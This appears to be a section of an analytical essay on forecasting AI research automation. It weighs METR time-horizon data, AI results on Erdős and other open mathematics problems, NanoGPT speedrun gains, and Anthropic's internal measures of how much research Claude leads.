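Tadepalli assumes a sharp boundary between the tasks an AI can do and those it can't. He justifies this with an explanation from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord proposed that an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

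2^(−*t*/*h*).

If an AI were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, long tasks would be harder only because they offer more chances to go wrong. An AI with a one-hour horizon would then complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Halving its failure rate per minute would double its horizon.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 repeated actions that hadn't worked in 12 of its 31 failed attempts, while the later o1 did so in 2 of 32. They attribute the growth of the horizon largely to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes. An AI that recovers from more of its errors can do longer tasks without learning any new skill.

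But a single failure rate for all tasks doesn't fit the data well. Under Ord's formula, the length at which an AI succeeds 80 percent of the time is about 3.1 times shorter than its horizon, but in the data it is four to six times shorter. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a bigger problem. Under the formula, an AI with an eight-minute horizon should complete 84 percent of two-minute tasks and only 7 percent of thirty-minute tasks, yet these tasks are almost equally difficult for AI.

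The strongest evidence against a single rate comes from repeated attempts. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of tasks of similar length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so if every attempt had roughly an even chance of success, nearly all the tasks would show mixed results.

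Ord's idea is more plausible if the failure rate differs between tasks. The rate could be close to zero on familiar work and very high on tasks that need a skill the AI lacks. The average success rate would then fall more slowly with task length than Ord's formula predicts, just as a mixture of easy and hard problems produces a power law.

The two versions differ on whether a laboratory that wants to automate research can make up for a short horizon with more attempts. It can if long tasks are hard only because mistakes accumulate. A task twice as long as the horizon would then take about four attempts on average, provided that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. But if an AI always fails at a third of the tasks near its horizon, more attempts will not solve those tasks.

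Tadepalli's model assumes that AI does every task below its horizon, but people have to do the ones it fails at, which also slows automation. If *a* is 0.86, each doubling of the horizon cuts the failure rate on much shorter tasks by about 45 percent. That is slower than the 60 percent per doubling that he calculates for long tasks, so failures on short tasks would eventually make up most of the remaining human work. The capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 2.3, which is still above one, but improving AI's reliability on ordinary work could matter more than extending its horizon.

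### Quick decisions that need judgement

Some of the most important work in research takes very little time. A researcher may need only a minute to choose which of ten experiments to run, and a bad choice can waste a month. If tasks are weighted by how many hours they take, that decision gets almost no weight, and an AI with a two-minute horizon should be able to make it. The decision is hard because it draws on years of experience, often called research taste.

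The tests contain little work of this kind. A computer can score the results, the goals are clear, and little depends on outside context. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. Tadepalli notes that the average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both. This suggests that the trend may hold for somewhat messier work, though not necessarily for work that depends on research taste.

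METR's November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, which may explain these results. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have accelerated on work that is harder to check.

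Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. The trends were similarly exponential, but METR expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. AI research includes several kinds of work, so one horizon may describe it poorly.

How long a given task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that, on real issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A time horizon of ten hours based on contractors' times could therefore be less than two hours based on maintainers' times.

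Such differences in level don't affect Tadepalli's conditions, which depend only on how fast the horizon grows. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so automation would arrive 1.8 years later but proceed at the same pace.

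Naam also reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, it is a more serious problem for Tadepalli's estimate. With his other inputs unchanged, the capability condition fails if the horizon for real research takes longer than about 15 months to double. But four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from other benchmarks instead of METR's own measurements.

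Tadepalli's model also can't represent AI developing better research taste than any person. He counts this as a gain in efficiency on a task AI can already do, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. A direct record of research work would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It has published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the list to replace his assumed tail.

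## What AI has solved and what it has left

Researchers who measure time horizons have to build their own test tasks, but mathematicians have kept lists of real unsolved problems for more than a century. In 2026, AI began to solve large numbers of these problems. If AI solves the easy ones first and then runs out of problems it can solve, solutions to a fixed list should come in a burst and then stop until a better model arrives.

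### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered cash prizes for solutions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", or five to six a month.

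Scientific American reports that AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that mathematicians had already published. New proofs were rarer. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that AI had solved problem 333, but within hours someone else found that Erdős had solved it in 1977. By early January, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

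Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao's account of this period, in which he counted "fifty-odd" problems solved with AI help, with about six hundred to go, and said that AI was good at "systematically exploring this long tail and knocking off the easiest of the problems". By "long tail" he meant the many obscure problems that get little attention, not the hard upper end of a difficulty distribution. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he thinks that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that nobody had seriously studied many of the easier ones. A problem may therefore have stayed open for fifty years despite being easy.

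The latest full count, from August 2026, is 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. The number of open problems had not fallen since Tao spoke, but AI may still have been solving them, because Bloom keeps adding problems. His list grew from nearly 1,000 to 1,217 in a year. The count also doesn't separate AI's solutions from people's, which are increasingly hard to tell apart. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

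The rate of solutions over time is even less certain. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR review of public records, dated the solutions by the papers that Bloom's site cites. It found an increase in 2024, which it could not explain, and another in 2026, which coincided with a surge of AI solutions. The review calls this very weak evidence, because Bloom warns against using his citations as dates.

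The review checked five older lists of problems, including David Hilbert's from 1900 and a hundred open problems compiled by the mathematician Ben Green. By then, AI had helped to solve two problems and half of another across the five lists, all in 2026. It had solved none of the 78 problems on a list in computational geometry.

### How often AI succeeds

The number of problems AI has solved is of little use without the number it attempted. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Some groups have reported both. Google DeepMind twice ran its systems on problems from Bloom's list. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. In October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model that had tried about 4,000 open problems across mathematics.

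| Date | Problems tried | New results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems (Google DeepMind) | 4 | 0.6% |
| May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems (Google DeepMind) | 9 | 2.5% |
| September 2026 | 68 difficult Erdős problems (GPT-6 Astra, the best of five models) | 2 | 3% |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 problems (OpenAI) | 372, including about 234 full solutions | 9% (6% in full) |

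The rising percentages don't measure progress exactly, because the problems and budgets differed. The September test was probably the hardest. It allowed only $300 per problem, and the AI had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) describes the Lean requirement as an added burden. The four other models in that test solved none of the problems.

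AI does far better on problems that people have already solved. First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems with solutions of at most 12 pages and let them work for 24 hours without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, two more than OpenAI's model had solved in the previous round, and a system built on top of it solved nine. AI therefore succeeds less often as problems get harder for people, at least across very different levels of difficulty.

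OpenAI's release fits this pattern less well. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 90 of the 372 problems come from an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The model had results on at least 18 percent of the problems it tried from that list, about twice its overall rate. Importance isn't the same as difficulty, but if the model could solve only problems that mathematicians had neglected, its success rate should have been lower on important ones.

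Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by trial and error than general proofs. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the other proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000.

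The 68 difficult Erdős problems are the closest thing to a fixed list of hard problems. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*. That is a quarter of the list in about two months, more than ten times the rate at which people had been solving ordinary problems on Bloom's site before August 2025. The attention the list attracted may explain part of the increase. Still, if AI had used up the easy problems in early 2026 and then stalled, one would expect the rate to have fallen.

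### Famous problems before obscure ones

At first, AI solved problems roughly in order of reputation, from least to most famous. The January 2026 results were on minor problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

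On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers, have a real part of exactly one half, apart from some known as the trivial zeros. The zeros determine how evenly prime numbers are spread. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that three days after the announcement, Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field.

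Yet three weeks before the Riemann proof, 51 of Bloom's 68 difficult problems were still open, and so were hundreds of less prominent ones. If AI solved problems strictly in order of human difficulty, it would have solved nearly all of these before the Riemann hypothesis.

One likely reason is that AI companies spend more on famous problems. A few weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI proved a weaker result, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more than three hours of computing. An obscure Erdős problem has typically received a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. If money is the main obstacle, existing models could solve many of the remaining problems, so the list of open problems overstates how many are too hard for AI.

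People may also have misjudged which problems are hard. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that Tao said in March that a proof would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields, and later speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The 7/8 result also surprised mathematicians, who had not expected anyone to prove it without proving the whole hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that, according to the paper, its main contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

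A problem can be hard for people because it needs tools from different fields that few people know. This is less of an obstacle for a model that has learned from the literature of every field. The unit distance counterexample, for instance, used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Rankings of difficulty by how long a problem has gone unsolved, or by how long people need for a task, may therefore be least reliable for the hardest problems.

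### What kind of solution the Riemann proof is

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. There is no human-readable version. Alpöge tried to produce one, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

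AI had an expert's help in finding the proof. By his own account, as summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence of what AI can do with an expert's help, which Cunningham and Shetty's model of independent agents leaves out. People may also have been close to a proof without AI. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft without it, which mathematicians are still checking.

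How much a solution speeds up later work depends on how much of it others can use. Many papers prove results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now proven without that assumption. New methods in the proof can't help people until someone understands them, although they might help AI sooner.

Other AI solutions have already led to further results. Within weeks of the unit distance result, mathematicians had improved on it, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Four papers in OpenAI's October release build on the 7/8 result. The release also includes a proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, which relies on two other new results in the release. In these cases, solving some problems brought others within reach, so the set of problems AI could solve was not fixed.

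### Small gains in AI research

Training methods are closer than number theory to the work that matters for takeoff. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest on which METR measured expenditure horizons, participants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes by April 2026. They did so in 77 steps, which cut the time by an average of about 4 percent each. Cunningham and Shetty list some of them:

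| Change | Found by | Cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques added together | People | 32% |
| FlexAttention, an existing software tool | People | 30% |
| Muon, a new rule for adjusting the network | People | 21% |
| Connections between distant layers, an idea from computer vision | People | 8% |
| Faster library calls in place of slow loops | AI | 1.2% |
| Two chip operations combined into one | AI | 0.9% |

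The AI changes are small and could have come from any handbook on fast code. But the two largest human gains also came from existing methods and tools, and an AI that knew the literature might have suggested them. AI joined the contest after people had already made many such gains, so it would be fairer to compare its records with human ones from the same months. Prime Intellect's results for Fable 5 showed that newer models are much better at catching up with the human record, although that is easier than improving on it.

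In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for about two days in a project called autoresearch. The agent tried about 700 changes to the code that trains a small language model and found about 20 that helped. Together they made training about 11 percent faster, or roughly half a percent each. It would take about 40 changes of that size to match Muon. The agent's changes included new values for settings and a different random seed. Karpathy was impressed that the gains were real and that he had missed them, but he didn't consider the work novel research yet.

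A larger gain can also matter little if it affects only a small part of the work. AlphaEvolve sped up a piece of Google's training code by 23 percent, but this shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent, which suggests the code took up about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve's better way of scheduling jobs in Google's data centres recovered 0.7 percent of the company's computing power worldwide, which is worth a lot of money but hardly changes the pace of AI research.

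The METR review found no clear sign of faster progress in seven public records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and a language model has contributed one change, which made it 0.6 percent faster. In a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, the AI company Hiverge used its system to cut the record time by about 23 percent, but that isn't an unusually large improvement for the contest.

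The review calls this somewhat puzzling, because a research team reported in January 2026 that a simple AI system beat the best known results on all five optimization problems it attempted. People may have spent less on AI for these records than for mathematics, or the remaining improvements may be harder for AI to find. Companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret. The public version of Fable 5 has safeguards that make it less useful for developing advanced language models, so people competing in public contests may not have access to the best AI for the job.

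### People and agents on the same task

Public records reflect both AI's ability and how much people choose to use it. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, avoided this by giving human experts and AI agents the same seven AI research tasks and the same amounts of time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The agents improved quickly at first and then slowed down, as the apple-picking model predicts.

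Those agents are long out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude speeds up the training code for a small model as much as it can. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Over that period, the achievable speed-up doubled about every two and a half months.

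This is a much larger lead than the agents had in RE-Bench, but the comparison covers only one working day of human effort. People overtook agents in RE-Bench because they kept improving when they had more time. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for what a researcher could do in a month, so we can't tell from this test whether people would still catch up.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap between poor and ideal supervision a method closed. Two researchers closed 23 percent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. They proposed and ran every experiment themselves, which is much more than adjusting settings. But people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry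 over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic concludes that AI can do most of the work that advances the field, because ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart and nearly all the work in between is incremental. Incremental work may take up most of researchers' time, but it is less clear that it produces most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gain in training efficiency to two changes, one of which was the Transformer.

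### What companies measure inside their laboratories

Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company based the estimate on its catalogue of 378 kinds of work, using ratings from its own models.

That rise is far faster than the simulations predict. In METR's forecasting model, going from 1 to 26 percent in six months would require a tail index *k* of about 2.8, four times the highest value METR considered. Even if effective compute grew twice as fast as in the model, *k* would have to be about 1.4. So either the middle of the distribution is much less spread out than METR assumed, or the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure the same thing as the share of tasks that AI can do.

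The second explanation is probably at least partly right. METR estimated that AI could already do 25 to 50 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026, but Anthropic's figure for the following month was below 1 percent. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added in May. An AI can do much of a project's work long before it leads the project, and a small gain in reliability may be enough for researchers to hand over the lead in many kinds of work at once. Tadepalli points out that AI companies report different statistics and that nobody knows whether these are the most useful for forecasting.

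The 26 percent also doesn't translate directly into faster research. Suppose AI did that share of the work at no cost and researchers moved to the rest. Research output would rise by at most 35 percent if the tasks can't substitute for each other, or by 83 percent with a σ of 0.5. Neither increase is enough to explain METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If AI is responsible for most of that acceleration, as METR thinks, much of its contribution must come from helping with work that people still lead.

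Both measurements leave out the information most important for estimating the difficulty distribution. Anthropic has published only totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the other 74 percent is slightly harder than what AI already does or out of reach for years. Anthropic also weights the work by staff time, so quick but important decisions hardly count. METR's estimate leaves out work without a clear specification, such as deciding what to build.

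### Jumps, a steady climb or a widening gap

Cunningham and Shetty predicted that each generation of agents would bring a jump in progress and then stall. The early Erdős results, RE-Bench and the speedrun fit this prediction. According to a comment in the newsletter Understanding AI, by August 2026 AI had still solved only 3 of the 50 problems in another Epoch AI collection, mostly the less interesting ones.

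AI has also made shallow finds first in software security, the field where it has probably had the largest effect on discovery. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 in roughly the first half of 2026. The METR review found that 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI had low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across the field, the number of severe flaws has grown more slowly than the total, though a flaw's severity isn't the same as how hard it is to find.

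Stalls are hard to find in mathematics. From May to November 2026, an important new result arrived at least every two months, and companies replaced their best models several times. Jumps this close together look like a steady climb, and headlines can't show whether any single model had run out of problems it could solve. To find out, researchers would have to run one model on the same list of problems with increasingly large budgets. If its success rate flattened at a few hundred dollars per problem, the model would be unable to solve the remaining problems, but if the rate kept rising, they would be solvable at a higher cost.

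The steady climb describes mathematics better so far. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the best AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. But the climb depends on new models continuing to arrive, and even in October, OpenAI's model made no progress on about 90% of the problems it tried.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. There is good evidence of a gap. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The models fell short at this ordinary office research in the same month that AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

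It is less clear whether the gap is growing, because few tests have followed open-ended work over time. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended engineering tasks rose from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. But another copy of Claude judged the results, and many of these tasks have a clear sign of success, such as a program that stops crashing. Being easy to check also isn't enough for rapid progress. A computer scores every entry in the NanoGPT speedrun and every new version of Stockfish, yet AI has contributed little to the public records of either. One difference is that checking a proof takes only computing time, whereas testing a chess program takes thousands of games.

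Lists of problems also overstate how well AI does on research as a whole. A problem usually gets onto a list because people can state it in a few sentences and agree on when it is solved. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit language models better than other areas of mathematics do. Research also involves deciding which question to ask, when to give up on an approach and whether to trust a surprising result, and no public list contains such decisions with their correct answers.

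Anthropic has made a small private test of research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the model's choice 51 percent of the time when testing the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent when testing the best model of April 2026. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, though much more slowly than its ability to speed up code. The figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.
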